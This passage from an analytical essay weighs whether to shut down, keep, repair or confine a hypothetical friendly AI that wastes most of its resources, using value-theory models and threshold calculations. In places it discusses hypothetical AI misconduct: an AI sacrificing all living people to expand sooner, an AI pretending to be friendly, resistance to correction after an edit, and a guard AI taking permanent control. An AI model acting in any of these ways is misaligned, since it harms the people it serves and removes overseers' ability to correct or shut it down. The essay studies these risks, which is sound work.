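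For v to level off, adding more happy people must matter less and less. The usual argument for this levelling off is that a person needs only so much. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But this shows only that extra resources do little for someone who is already rich. The AI could instead use those resources to support new people, and the first meal would matter as much to each of them as to anyone else.

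That is possible if the value of a future has an upper limit, but Forethought finds problems with every version of this view. If the limit applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless other civilizations, humanity's contribution is too small to bring the total noticeably closer to the limit. A hundred times as many happy people would then add almost exactly a hundred times as much value, and v for the wasteful AI returns to about 0.01.

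The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. However, people who reason this way may prefer one action even when another is at least as likely to make the universe reach any given level of value. They also have to decide whether to apply the limit to good and bad separately and then subtract the bad from the good, or to subtract first and then apply the limit.

This choice matters for the running case if any of the waste is harmful. Suppose 1% of the AI's resources does good, 0.1% runs simulations that suffer, and the rest computes digits of pi. Using the formula above for both good and bad,

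counted separately: 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41

subtracted first: v at 0.01 − 0.001 = 0.009, or about 0.90.

Someone who counts good and bad separately will therefore care a lot about what the useless activity is. Forethought gives a more extreme example of a civilization living around 10²² stars, where one part in 10²² is bad. If one star's worth of good is enough to reach half of the maximum value, one star's worth of bad is enough to subtract just as much.

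Subtracting first avoids this, but it lets tiny changes have huge effects. If millions of galaxies of happiness and misery balanced exactly, the whole would be no better than extinction, yet one more happy solar system could lift the total above half of the best feasible value. A commenter under MacAskill and finm's summary proposes multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of their number that levels off, so that adding a solar system would change almost nothing. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng made a similar proposal. MacAskill thinks it would probably make early extinction look desirable, since large populations could do unlimited harm but only limited good.

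These problems count against the figure of 0.91, but the figure of 0.01 also has unwelcome consequences. Someone who accepts proportional value must prefer a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed common-sense utopia limited to the solar system. Neither view fits most people's judgements in every case.

### Several things that must all go right

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise good future, often without anyone noticing. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished criminals cruelly. Often even the victims didn't see these practices as wrong.

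Future societies could make equally serious mistakes about whose lives matter or what makes a life go well. If people own digital minds as they own software today, those minds may be far worse off than they could have been. If digital minds get full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and so control society, which would be a disaster on the view that human values are especially important. Forethought argues that many such questions have no answer that is acceptable on most reasonable moral views.

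A person with a good job, close friends and plenty of money may still have a poor life because of chronic pain. Yudkowsky gives the similar example of a mind without boredom, which gets almost everything right except variety. Multiplying the scores for each feature is one way to represent how a single flaw can remove most of the value. Forethought gives six scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but have a product of only 0.021.

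On this view, v may have little to do with x. If the size of the future is one of the features and counts in proportion, it scores 0.01, so v is at most 0.01. If size isn't one of them, the wasteful AI could score 0.9 on all ten, which would make v about 0.35. Using the other 99% of its resources might then change nothing, because the lost value could come from a lack of freedom or the treatment of digital minds. People also couldn't judge v by how content they felt, because future people might design themselves to be satisfied with much less than they could have had.

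Multiplication also limits what people can expect from a successor. The researcher Carl Shulman, commenting on MacAskill and finm's summary, points out that if value is so fragile, people who fix one flaw will still have many others. For example, ten features that score 0.5 each give a v of about 0.001. Perfecting one doubles v but still leaves 99.8% of the possible value missing. Shulman concludes that far more is at stake in worlds where people would get most things right unless a catastrophe stopped them.

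MacAskill replies that this depends on the number of features. Shulman's objection holds with a hundred features but may not with five, and some actions could improve several features at once. Moorhouse adds that it would help if the features tended to succeed or fail together. If each of ten features has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0, the expected product of their scores is 1/1024 when they are independent and 1/2 when they always match.

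Shulman's objection weakens the argument that a low v favours replacing the wasteful AI. If value is low because so many things have to go right, the successor will probably get some of them wrong too. Replacement looks better if the successor would have good judgement in general, since that would improve all its scores together.

The multiplicative model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since every score lies between 0 and 1. Moorhouse says in the discussion thread that he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep the argument focused, not because they think them unlikely or unimportant. This is a serious gap when deciding whether to shut down the AI, because a near miss could be worse than extinction, which would make v negative.

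*Liberalism Forever* (2026) objects that writing of this kind pays too little attention to institutions, which can steer societies towards or away from disaster. Choosing good institutions may be more important than imagining the best possible future. For people living under the wasteful AI, that means asking whether they can still discover and correct mistakes. A v of 0.35 is much less worrying if courts, elections and open debate can raise it over time than if the AI has fixed it permanently.

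A participant in the discussion thread asks why anyone should aim at a tiny target they will probably miss, when they could settle for a very good future that is easier to reach. Moorhouse hopes that in practice both approaches recommend much the same actions, such as preventing anyone from gaining too much power. The participant replies with the philosopher Gerald Gaus's idea that the nearest good outcome may lie in the opposite direction from the best one. The wasteful AI could be an example. It already has enormous power, and the better its protection works, the less chance people have of reaching something better.

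### Counting only the people who exist

Some philosophers hold that people have duties to those who are alive or will exist anyway, but no general reason to create more happy people. On this "person-affecting" view, Bostrom's 10³⁸ missing lives are no loss to anyone. He calculated that sudden extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from the about six billion people then alive. That would be a terrible disaster, but he thought it comparable in scale to continuing tragedies such as poverty and disease.

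On this view, v depends on how much the idle 99% of resources could do for the same people. The AI already keeps everyone healthy and safe, so v is close to 1 if more resources would add little to that. But Bostrom suggests that advanced technology might extend their lives indefinitely and greatly expand their minds, and he sees no clear reason why such benefits should shrink sharply beyond some point. If the AI gives each person 100 good years and could have given them 10,000, v is 0.01 again.

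Delay also matters more on this view. A thousand years of waste is trivial over the lifetime of a galaxy, but everyone now alive might die before the waste ended. Bostrom concludes that people who hold this view should balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that the living will die of old age before they can benefit. An 80-year-old may therefore have a stronger reason than a 20-year-old to want the AI repaired quickly.

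Future people are hard to include in this calculation. Bostrom notes that any action with large effects on the future will very likely also change who is born, for example because different sperm will fertilize different eggs. Shutting down the AI would do this too, so almost nobody born a century later would have existed if it had stayed on. The choice would therefore make very few of them better or worse off.

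### Putting suffering first

Other people think that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. MacAskill's own estimate, after taking different moral views into account, is that bad things like suffering should get about four to ten times as much weight as good things like happiness. Suppose value is proportional to resources, and the useful 1% creates happiness worth 0.01 and suffering equal to a twentieth of that. With suffering weighted ten times,

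v = 0.01 − 10 × 0.0005 = 0.005.

With a weight of four, v would be 0.008. With a weight of more than 20, it would be negative, and extinction would be better.

For people whose priority is preventing suffering, wasted resources can even be good. A machine that computes digits of pi presumably feels nothing, and while it occupies a planet, nobody can build anything there that suffers. Forethought mentions that some people with this view would prefer to keep most of the universe as a permanent nature reserve, which others would regard as an almost total loss.

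Someone who counts only suffering can't use v, because v scores extinction 0 and something better 1, while they would regard a painless extinction as at least as good as any other future. They could still compare AIs by how much suffering each would cause or prevent. For them, an AI that protects people and does nothing else might be one of the better options, and the chance of a near miss would be the main reason not to replace it.

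Views that put no limit on how bad suffering can get have similar results, even if they also count happiness. In one of Forethought's examples, the worst feasible future scores −10,000 on such a view. A one-in-10,000 chance of that outcome would cancel out the difference between extinction and the best feasible future.

### Deciding without knowing which view is right

Since none of these views is clearly correct, people might average them. Someone who thinks proportional value and levelling off are equally likely could give the wasteful AI a v of (0.01 + 0.91)/2 = 0.46. Forethought averages three views, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8, and gets about 0.53.

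But the average arbitrarily gives every view the same distance between extinction and the best feasible future. Forethought points out that in the 1920s astronomers began to realize that the universe within reach was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On the proportional view, this made the best feasible future more than a billion times better. To keep the distance between extinction and that future the same, anyone averaging this way would have had to give the proportional view about a billionth of its former influence over ordinary choices, just because the universe was bigger.

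The choice of scale can reverse a decision. Forethought compares two options:

| Outcome | Cautious option | Ambitious option |
|---|---|---|
| Near-best future | 5% | 70% |
| Common-sense utopia | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

If people scale every moral view to have the same difference in value between extinction and the best future, the cautious option is clearly better and the ambitious one is far worse than extinction. If they instead scale the views in pairs, using outcomes that both views value equally, the ambitious option is much better. Keeping a wasteful AI resembles the cautious option and replacing it resembles the ambitious one, so people who agree on all the probabilities could still disagree about shutdown.

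### When a fully effective AI could be worse

Wasting resources might protect people who are alive now. A fully effective friendly AI might sacrifice all of them to create far more good lives later, a problem called the "astronomical sacrifice dilemma".

The argument starts from the proportional view. Bostrom's larger estimate implies that a delay of less than 10⁻¹⁹ seconds prevents as many lives as there are people on Earth today. A thousandth of a second is enough even under his estimate for biological humans. Suppose the AI could launch its first spacecraft a day sooner by taking the energy and materials that keep people alive. If it could also raise new people elsewhere from embryos or run them on computers, it wouldn't need the present population to survive. It would then kill everyone it was supposed to help, while still having good aims by its own standard.

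Bostrom's argument about safety weakens this reasoning. Over a billion years, a one-year delay loses only a billionth of the total. If leaving people alive gives the AI even a slightly better chance of discovering a mistake in its plans, the delay is worthwhile. But an AI that was sure it had nothing left to learn from people would lose this reason to spare them.

A firm rule reserving the solar system for its inhabitants would be safer, and it would set aside about one part in 10²² of the resources, since 10²² stars are within reach. Starting with materials from elsewhere would delay the AI, but even a thousand years is a tiny fraction of the time available. The dilemma is therefore mainly a problem for an AI that only maximizes the total. MacAskill explicitly doesn't claim that people should always maximize the good by any means, and an AI's makers needn't build that principle into it.

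An ineffective AI might never face the dilemma, because it spends its spare resources calculating pi and has no plan to fill the universe with people. That is an advantage for the people living under it, provided that the calculation doesn't eventually require the Earth too. But if engineers repaired the AI by redirecting the other 99% of its resources towards creating as many good lives as possible, they could give it a reason to sacrifice the people it protects. They would need to secure those people's share of the resources before making the AI more effective.

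### What each view implies for the 1% case

| View | v | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Value grows in proportion to resources | 0.01 | Close to 1 if people can repair the AI within a few thousand years; far below 0.01 if it never leaves Earth |
| Value levels off | About 0.91 | About 0.41 if 0.1% of the resources causes suffering and people count good and bad separately |
| Value is the product of ten features | About 0.35 if each scores 0.9 | About 0.04 if one of the ten scores 0.1 instead |
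| Only people who exist anyway count | Close to 1 if more resources would barely help them | 0.01 if the idle resources could give them 100 times as many good years |
| Suffering counts ten times as much as happiness | 0.005 if value is proportional and suffering is a twentieth of happiness | Below 0 if suffering is more than a tenth of happiness |
| Only suffering counts | Cannot use this scale | The ranking of AIs depends on how much suffering each causes or prevents |
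| Proportional value and levelling off are equally likely | 0.46 | A different way of comparing the two scales |

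## Decision models: shut down, keep or repair

People living under an ineffective friendly AI know roughly the value, v, of the outcome they have. A successor could be worth much more or much less. A small model shows how low v must be before replacing the AI is worth the risk. It assumes the AI would let people switch it off.

### The threshold

After a shutdown, there is a probability g that the successor is fully good and worth 1, a probability m that it is as ineffective as the present AI and worth v, and a probability c that it is catastrophic and worth −L. Extinction is worth 0, so L is 0 if the catastrophe is extinction and 1 if the outcome is as far below extinction as the best future is above it.

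Keeping the AI is worth v, so people should shut it down only if

g + mv − cL > v.

The three probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − m is the same as g + c, and the condition becomes

v < (g − cL) / (g + c).

The chance of another ineffective AI no longer appears, because such an AI would leave people where they started. For a given L, the threshold depends only on the ratio of g to c, so a 3% chance of success with a 3% chance of catastrophe gives the same threshold as a 30% chance of each.

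If g = c = 0.3, m = 0.4 and the catastrophe is extinction, the threshold is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Someone who thinks value is proportional to the resources put to good use puts v at 0.01 and should shut the AI down, because the gamble is worth 0.304. Someone who thinks value levels off should keep the AI, because they put v at 0.91 and the gamble at 0.664.

If L is 1, the threshold is (0.3 − 0.3)/0.6 = 0 and both people should keep the AI. For the first person, the gamble is now worth 0.004, less than half of what they already have.

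With m still at 0.4, other guesses give these thresholds:

| Fully good successor (g) | Catastrophe (c) | Threshold if L = 0 | Threshold if L = 1 | Threshold if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 45% | 0.25 | Always keep | Always keep |
| 30% | 30% | 0.50 | 0 | Always keep |
| 45% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.50 | Always keep |
| 55% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 59% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

A person with v at 0.91 would shut the AI down only if success were about ten times as likely as catastrophe, or about 21 times as likely if L is 1.

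### Trying again

If the successor turns out to be just as ineffective, people could shut that down too. Suppose each attempt is free and has the same odds as the last. Let W be the value of carrying on until an attempt ends in success or catastrophe. Then

W = g + mW − cL, so W = (g − cL) / (g + c).

This is the same threshold as before, so being able to try again doesn't change who should start. People consider a second attempt only when they are back where they began, facing the same choice. Repetition does add value to a gamble that is already worth taking. At v = 0.01 and L = 0, one attempt is worth 0.304 and repeated attempts are worth 0.5.

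Attempts would not be free, though, because the AI prevents wars and epidemics that could return while it is off. If there is a 10% chance of extinction before each successor is ready, and L is 0, then

W = 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.4W), so W = 0.27 / 0.64, or about 0.42.

The chance of another ineffective AI now matters, because people must go through the dangerous gap again after each one. With g and c at 3% each and m at 94%, people who survived every gap would need about 17 attempts on average to get a different result. The threshold drops to about 0.18.

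### How likely a near miss is

The threshold falls quickly as L rises, so the decision depends heavily on how often a failed attempt at friendliness ends worse than extinction. L is an average over all possible catastrophes. If 27 of the 30 percentage points in c are extinction and the other three are a near miss worth −10, then L is 1. That 3% chance of a near miss is enough to change the decision from "shut down" to "keep" for the person whose v is 0.01.

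*The AI design space near the FAI*, the 2012 post that warned about near misses, suggests why they could be so bad. An AI that is indifferent to people might kill them in passing, but one that cares about them in a slightly wrong way will keep doing things to them. The post describes an AI that cuts each person's brain apart to satisfy the slightly different desires of the two hemispheres. It adds that if a discovery in physics or mathematics upsets an AI's built-in human values, the AI will subject people to the consequences, while an AI without such values may have no reason to involve them.

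The post's author, a game developer, adds that programmers get software to work mainly by running it and fixing what goes wrong, and that they can't even write an autopilot that is safe on the first try. The post compares building a friendly AI to crossing a minefield with a mine detector that works by hitting the ground.

The post expresses less concern about AIs built with no attempt at friendliness, partly because of the example of humans. Evolution was not directed at helping other species, yet humans spend some of their wealth on protecting whales and wild places. This is a single example, and humans have also built factory farms. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012.

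One reply to the post is that people aren't skilled enough to come close to building a friendly AI, and are far more likely to build an AI that kills everyone. That would make c large but keep L near 0.

The same dispute appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a LessWrong discussion from the same year. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an AI designed to be friendly would still turn out as badly as an unfriendly one more than 90% of the time, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. The first reply is that not trying is worse, because then a bad outcome is almost certain.

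That reply works if extinction is the worst possible outcome, because any attempt that raises g is then an improvement. Another participant objects that trying could make extinction less likely but a world worse than extinction more likely. The participants then discuss whether such a world is more likely when builders aim for friendliness or when they don't. One answers that the easiest way to build a truly evil AI is to try to build a friendly one and get a sign wrong. The participants offer no evidence of how often that would happen, and they could not have had any.

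Sotala and Gloor explain that if an AI contains a complete description of what humans value and tries to maximize those values, a change as small as a sign error could make it minimize them instead. They discuss Yudkowsky's proposal never to give an AI the complete description. An AI built this way would lack the information it needed to find outcomes worse than death, even if the sign of its goal were flipped.

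A near miss can happen without a sign error. In what Sotala and Gloor call "flawed realization", an AI might give too much weight to a value that some people have held. For example, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth in Victorian London thought that preventing "improper" dreams mattered more than preventing pain.

These arguments support building a less ambitious successor. Suppose builders give it a limited goal, so that success is worth 0.6 instead of 1 but failure is never worse than extinction. With g = c = 0.3, the threshold is 0.18/0.6 = 0.3. The threshold for the ambitious design with L at 1 was 0. People with v at 0.01 should therefore reject the ambitious design but accept the limited one.

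### What the first failure teaches

Karnofsky's main reason for pessimism was that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way. The wasteful AI provides unusually safe feedback, because its builders made a serious mistake and everyone is still alive to study it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects such study to produce results quickly. Before anyone has a powerful AI, safety researchers must work with theories and weaker systems. Once they have a powerful one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help them, which Bostrom calls a "safety windfall". He assumes very fast progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and very little after that. He has no measurements to support these durations.

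Suppose this study raises g from 0.3 to 0.45 and lowers c from 0.3 to 0.15. With L at 1, the threshold rises from 0 to 0.5, and someone with v at 0.01 now has good reason to replace the AI. But the builders can learn most of this while the AI is still running, by reading its code and watching what it does with its computers.

The failure also counts against the builders, who wrongly thought their AI would use its power well. They may have been lucky that the mistake led to harmless waste. If they build the same design again, m will be high. If they change it enough to remove the waste, they may break the part that made it safe. A bold redesign can therefore raise both g and c, which leaves the threshold about where it was.

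### Repairing the AI

There are alternatives to shutting down the AI and replacing it. *Value achievement dilemma*, a page on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses how intelligent life from Earth can achieve an acceptable share of its potential value. One solution is to build an AI with the right goals, but the page allows for others that meet two conditions: they must be easier or safer than the easiest AI that would do the job, and they must open a clear path to a good future. The first condition is useful for comparing repair with replacement, and the second makes it harder to settle for a world that is merely safe.

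Repair avoids the dangerous gap, because the hospitals and peacekeeping continue while engineers work on the rest. The engineers can also make one change at a time and reverse any that goes wrong. The threshold formula still applies, but g is now the chance that the repair succeeds and c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe.

A repair can be worth trying even if it will probably fail. For example, a repair might have a 20% chance of working and a 1% chance of catastrophe, and otherwise change nothing. When L is 0, it is worth trying if v is below 0.2/0.21, or about 0.95, so even the person with v at 0.91 should try it. When L is 1, the threshold drops to about 0.905, so that person should leave the AI alone, though only by a small margin.

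If the fault is a wrong belief, engineers can correct it without changing the AI's aims. If the fault is in its goal, they have to edit the part of the AI that keeps everyone alive, and a bad edit could turn a harmless AI into a near miss. They also need the AI to stay corrigible, because if an edit made it resist correction, they could no longer repair it or shut it down.

### Confining it to its useful part

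Engineers could instead leave the AI's goal unchanged and take away the 99% of its resources that it wastes. The AI would keep the computers that run the hospitals, and people would put the rest to better use.

Arbital gives an example of confinement that goes too far: a hypothetical AI locked inside three layers of simulation and allowed to output only proofs of theorems people have chosen. A separate program checks each proof and reports a single 1 or 0 at a fixed time. This might well be safe, but nobody has a plan for saving the world that needs only a list of proven theorems. A confined friendly AI that still cured diseases would be far more useful, but it might no longer be able to stop anyone from building something worse.

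Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has similarly objected that if a safe AI needs ten times as many resources as an unsafe one to do the same things, people will need very good coordination to keep anyone from using the unsafe one. He would require a safe system to act in the world nearly as effectively as any unsafe system that the same technology allows. He thinks his disagreement with those who ask for less is probably about how fast AI will develop.

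The AI in the 1% case is ten times less efficient than the one in his example. A rival that wasted nothing could match it with a hundredth of its resources. While the wasteful AI holds most of the world's computers, a rival may struggle to collect even that many. If people confine the AI and release the other 99% to whoever wants it, a rival that wasted nothing could overtake the AI with just over a hundredth of the released computers. People would therefore need to control who got those computers, which nobody else could use while the AI was running its useless calculation on them.

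### Keeping it as a guard

People could keep the AI mainly to hold off worse AIs while they design a better one. Arbital counts such an AI as a contribution, even if its goals are only partly right, because it changes the situation in which people solve the rest of the problem.

*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a 2010 LessWrong post, describes a "shield AI" that would value keeping the world roughly as it is. It would find and destroy any AI that was gaining power too quickly, and it could take at most a fixed amount of each of several thousand kinds of resources. According to the post, nobody could prove such an AI friendly, but it might still be safer than a world full of people tinkering with self-improving AIs.

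With the earlier odds and L at 1, a person with v at 0.01 should not replace the AI today. Suppose they keep it as a guard for 50 years, with a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and the designers use the time to reach g = 0.6, c = 0.1 and m = 0.3. Replacing it then is worth 0.503, and the chance of surviving until then is about 95%, so the plan is worth about 0.48, or 48 times as much as keeping the AI forever. The figures are invented, but the gain is so large that the plan would still be better if they were far too optimistic.

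With those odds, a person with v at 0.91 would still not replace the AI after 50 years and would want the designers to continue.

The plan depends on people being able to remove the shield later. The 2010 post predicts that they could overpower it once they had a provably friendly AI and millions of supporters. But if physics or mathematics limits how powerful any AI can become, and the shield is already close to that limit, nobody may ever be able to remove it.

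A comment in the Karnofsky discussion describes how that could happen by accident. Someone tries to build a friendly AI, and it takes over the world's computers and halts most other work on AI. Then it holds itself back, perhaps because its formal decision rule makes it overreact to tiny chances of enormous rewards. The commenter thinks this could be worse than letting many AIs with different goals compete, because competition would prevent a self-limiting AI from taking permanent control.

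### Shutting it down and building none

People who fear every successor might prefer no powerful AI. On MacAskill's illustrative figures, having no AI in charge is better than having one that permanently wastes most of the future. If so, shutting the AI down would be right even for people with no plan for a better one.

But after shutting down one powerful AI, people would still know how to build another. According to Arbital, life from Earth will end up in one of two stable conditions, extinction or superintelligence. If so, a ban on powerful AI would only postpone the choice.

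Bostrom lists ways a ban or a long pause could make things worse. Work might continue in secret, or move to the least cooperative countries. If governments exempted their armed forces, AI would become more military and less open. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so progress would be sudden once the pause ended. A government strong enough to enforce the ban could become tyrannical. A temporary pause could also become permanent.

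He wrote this about a world that has not yet built superintelligence. After a shutdown, some of these dangers would be greater, because the AI's builders, code and computers would still exist. One would be smaller, because people who had seen what a powerful AI can do would find it harder to dismiss the warnings.

### The value of waiting

Shutting down the AI may be irreversible, but people who keep it running can usually shut it down later. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping such a choice open has value when people expect to learn more, because an irreversible choice prevents them from using what they learn.

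For example, let v be 0.4, with g = c = 0.3, m = 0.4 and L = 0. This is below the threshold, and shutting down now is worth 0.46. Now suppose that in a year the designers will know exactly what kind of successor they would get. People who wait can replace the AI only if the answer is good, which is worth

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58.

So they should wait, although shutting down now is better than never shutting down. When L is 1, shutting down now is worth only 0.16, but waiting is still worth 0.58, because someone who knows that a catastrophe is coming can avoid it.

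People would learn less from real tests. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of catastrophe, and researchers repeat the test each time they have cut the risk by a fifth. A system whose risk is 80% at the first of three tests passes all three about 3.5% of the time, while one that starts at 5% does so about 88% of the time. Systems that start at 20% and 10% pass all three about 59% and 78% of the time, so people can infer little from a pass about which of those two systems they have. Bostrom concludes that people should choose a policy that responds to test results rather than a fixed date, and that tests help only if someone is willing to act on the results.

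In his paper, he also calculates how long to wait. In his simplest model, he considers only the remaining life expectancy of people now alive, which he puts at 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1400, or about 97%. This is the threshold from the beginning of this section with m = 0, L = 0 and v = 40/1400.

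The 97% figure doesn't apply to the 1% case, where the AI already cures diseases. If people living under it can expect another 700 years, v is 0.5 on this measure, and they should accept a risk of no more than 50%.

They should also wait much longer. Write h₀ for the yearly death rate before the launch, h₁ for the rate after it, p₀ for the risk of catastrophe today, and r for the rate at which that risk falls. Bostrom's best waiting time is

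t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(h₀ + r) / (h₀ − h₁)].

If people die at today's rate, the risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth each year, and success would give people 1,400 years of life, t* is about 4.5 years. If people already expect to live 700 years, t* is about 36 years, by which time the risk is below 1%. If the wasteful AI already gives them the full 1,400 years, a longer life is no reason to replace it.

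The difference is smaller in Bostrom's fuller models. In some of them, people discount the future by 3% a year, expect life to be much better after the launch, and make most of their safety progress early. In these models, if ordinary deaths fell to the low rate before the launch, the best pause would be longer, but not dramatically.

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) compares the one-time risk of launching an AI with the dangers that build up while people wait. As Bostrom summarizes it, people should launch once the yearly proportional improvement in safety falls to the level of the yearly background risk. If the wasteful AI leaves a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, people should delay launching a successor as long as another year's work would raise its chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than 0.1% of the current value. Binder was surprised by how easily taking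 a risk of a few percent could turn out to be rational, but calls any such estimate very speculative.

In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom says that he left out the analysis from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival, and that finding the best date all things considered would require it. For the AI in the 1% case, his earlier comparison of delay with extinction implies that adding this analysis would favour patience if the guard holds.

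Waiting can also become a habit. When the chosen day arrives, people may say "not today" and set another date. Bostrom compares this to someone who has resolved to swim but balks at the cold water each time. He thinks rivals would normally end the delays, so the danger is greatest when one actor controls the timing. A world with a single guardian AI is such a case.

The option to shut down may not last, so keeping options open could mean acting soon. The more of the world's infrastructure the AI runs, the more people lose when it stops. If the chance of extinction before each attempt rises from 10% to 50%, the threshold in the running example falls from 0.42 to about 0.19. Someone with v at 0.3 should then shut the AI down at the lower risk but keep it at the higher one, even though neither the AI nor its likely successor has changed.

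### When anyone can press the switch

The discussion so far has assumed that people decide together. If several people can each shut down the AI alone, whoever is most optimistic about its successor decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that such a group will act too often, even if everyone in it wants what is best for all.

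In their model, each of N people estimates the value of an action, and each estimate has an independent random error. Suppose shutting down is in truth a mistake, and its value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. One person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking it is a good idea. The chance that at least one of N people thinks so is

1 − 0.84ᴺ,

which is about 50% for four people and 82% for ten. Nobody in the group is careless or biased. The curse is worse when nobody can undo the action, as with a shutdown that lets a successor take over.

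Requiring everyone to agree creates the opposite problem. If shutting down is right by the same margin but any of five people can block it, at least one will wrongly do so about 58% of the time. A majority vote among the five would be wrong in either case only about 3% of the time. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent, which is unlikely if they have all read the same safety report.

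Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone hold back enough to cancel the bias. These people can discuss the evidence first, though that won't always produce agreement. They can also set a higher threshold for acting on their own estimates. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate the value of acting at more than 0.54 standard deviations, and with four people the threshold rises to 1. Someone able to shut down the AI should consider why others who could have done so have not.

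*Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a LessWrong post, points out that the "naive" people in the model never learn from what others do. If someone sees that four colleagues with the same switch have not pressed it, that is evidence against pressing it, and they may need no further rule. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends people who act without society's consent. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding that the historical record does not clearly support conformity.

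That point is serious for inventors and whistleblowers, whose mistakes other people can often correct, but much weaker for a shutdown that could end in extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. The curse also applies to successors. If ten groups could each build one after a shutdown, the group that worries least about c will probably finish first, so c should describe that group's AI.

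### Where the model fails

Every probability in these calculations is a guess. With L at 1, moving ten percentage points from c to g raises the threshold from 0 to 0.33, while moving ten points from g to c means always keeping the AI. There is no record of earlier attempts from which to estimate g or c that closely.

L is even harder to estimate, because people disagree about what it measures as well as about the facts. Sotala and Gloor note that for a classical utilitarian, who adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, 10²⁰ miserable lives are as bad as 10²⁰ happy lives are good. On this view, a near miss that filled the universe with misery instead of happiness would have an L of about 1. People who give priority to the worst off, or who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, would set L much higher.

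With g = c = 0.3 and v = 0.01, the better option changes at L = 0.98. A small error in L matters little near that point, because the two options are worth almost the same. But if L were 10,000, as in Forethought's extreme example, even a successor with a 30% chance of success would be worth the risk only if its chance of catastrophe were below 0.003%. No engineer could promise that, so someone who set L that high would keep almost any friendly AI.

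The model also takes the AI's good intentions for granted. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it is only pretending to be friendly and will eventually produce an outcome worth −1. Keeping an AI with v at 0.01 is then worth

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 1 = −0.0001,

slightly worse than extinction. With v at 0.91, the same suspicion lowers the value of keeping it only to about 0.89. The people who think the AI achieves least therefore also have the least reason to tolerate any doubt about its motives.

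## Models of the off-switch: who can tell that the activity is useless

Any decision to shut down a wasteful AI assumes that people can recognize waste, but an activity that looks useless may have a purpose they haven't thought of. Someone who knew nothing about computers might think it pointless to calculate pi, even if engineers were doing it to test a new machine for faults. An AI far cleverer than people could have many reasons they don't grasp, though some of those reasons could be mistaken.

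People have to judge the AI's activity, and the AI has to decide whether to trust their judgement. Both depend on who is more likely to be mistaken.

### Waiting for the universe to cool

Doing nothing might even be the best plan. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggested that advanced alien civilizations might be sitting idle until the universe has cooled. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through a hot summer. They had been asking what the best outcome for a civilization would be, and noticed that their answer might also explain why astronomers have never seen aliens.

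The idea relies on a law of physics. A computer that erases one bit of information at temperature T must give off heat of at least

kT ln 2,

where k is a constant. At a thousandth of the temperature, the same energy pays for a thousand times as many erasures. Because the universe cools as it expands, a civilization that wants to compute as much as possible might store its energy now and use it in the far future.

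An AI with this plan would look extremely wasteful, because it might use 1% of its resources to look after people and leave the rest untouched for longer than the Sun will shine. But if the physics were right, waiting could eventually support far more happy lives than using the resources right away.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argued that waiting brings no such benefit. The temperature of the universe matters only if the computer has to release its waste heat into empty space. At present there is plenty of matter that has not reached equilibrium. A computer can use this matter at any time to absorb the disorder its erasures create, so it gains nothing by waiting for the universe to cool. If they are right, the idle AI has good aims but is mistaken about thermodynamics.

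Bennett had been publishing on the thermodynamics of computing since the 1970s. People living under an idle AI might have no such specialist, or several who disagreed. If the AI explained its plan, they would at least have an argument to check, but if nobody could follow the explanation, they would have to judge by what the AI did.

### What behaviour reveals

Even if nobody can find a use for the digits of pi, people need to know whether the AI wants the digits for their own sake or wrongly believes they help, because correcting a belief is much safer than editing a goal.

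Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle this. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation:

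p(R) = π.

An observer sees only π. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them, such as one that ignores the reward and always produces π. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any aim. The AI in the 1% case has at least four explanations:

| What the AI wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Healthy people and digits of pi | Very well |
| Only what is good for people | Badly, because it thinks the digits help them |
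| The opposite of everything it achieves | As badly as possible, always choosing what serves its aim least |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed routine |

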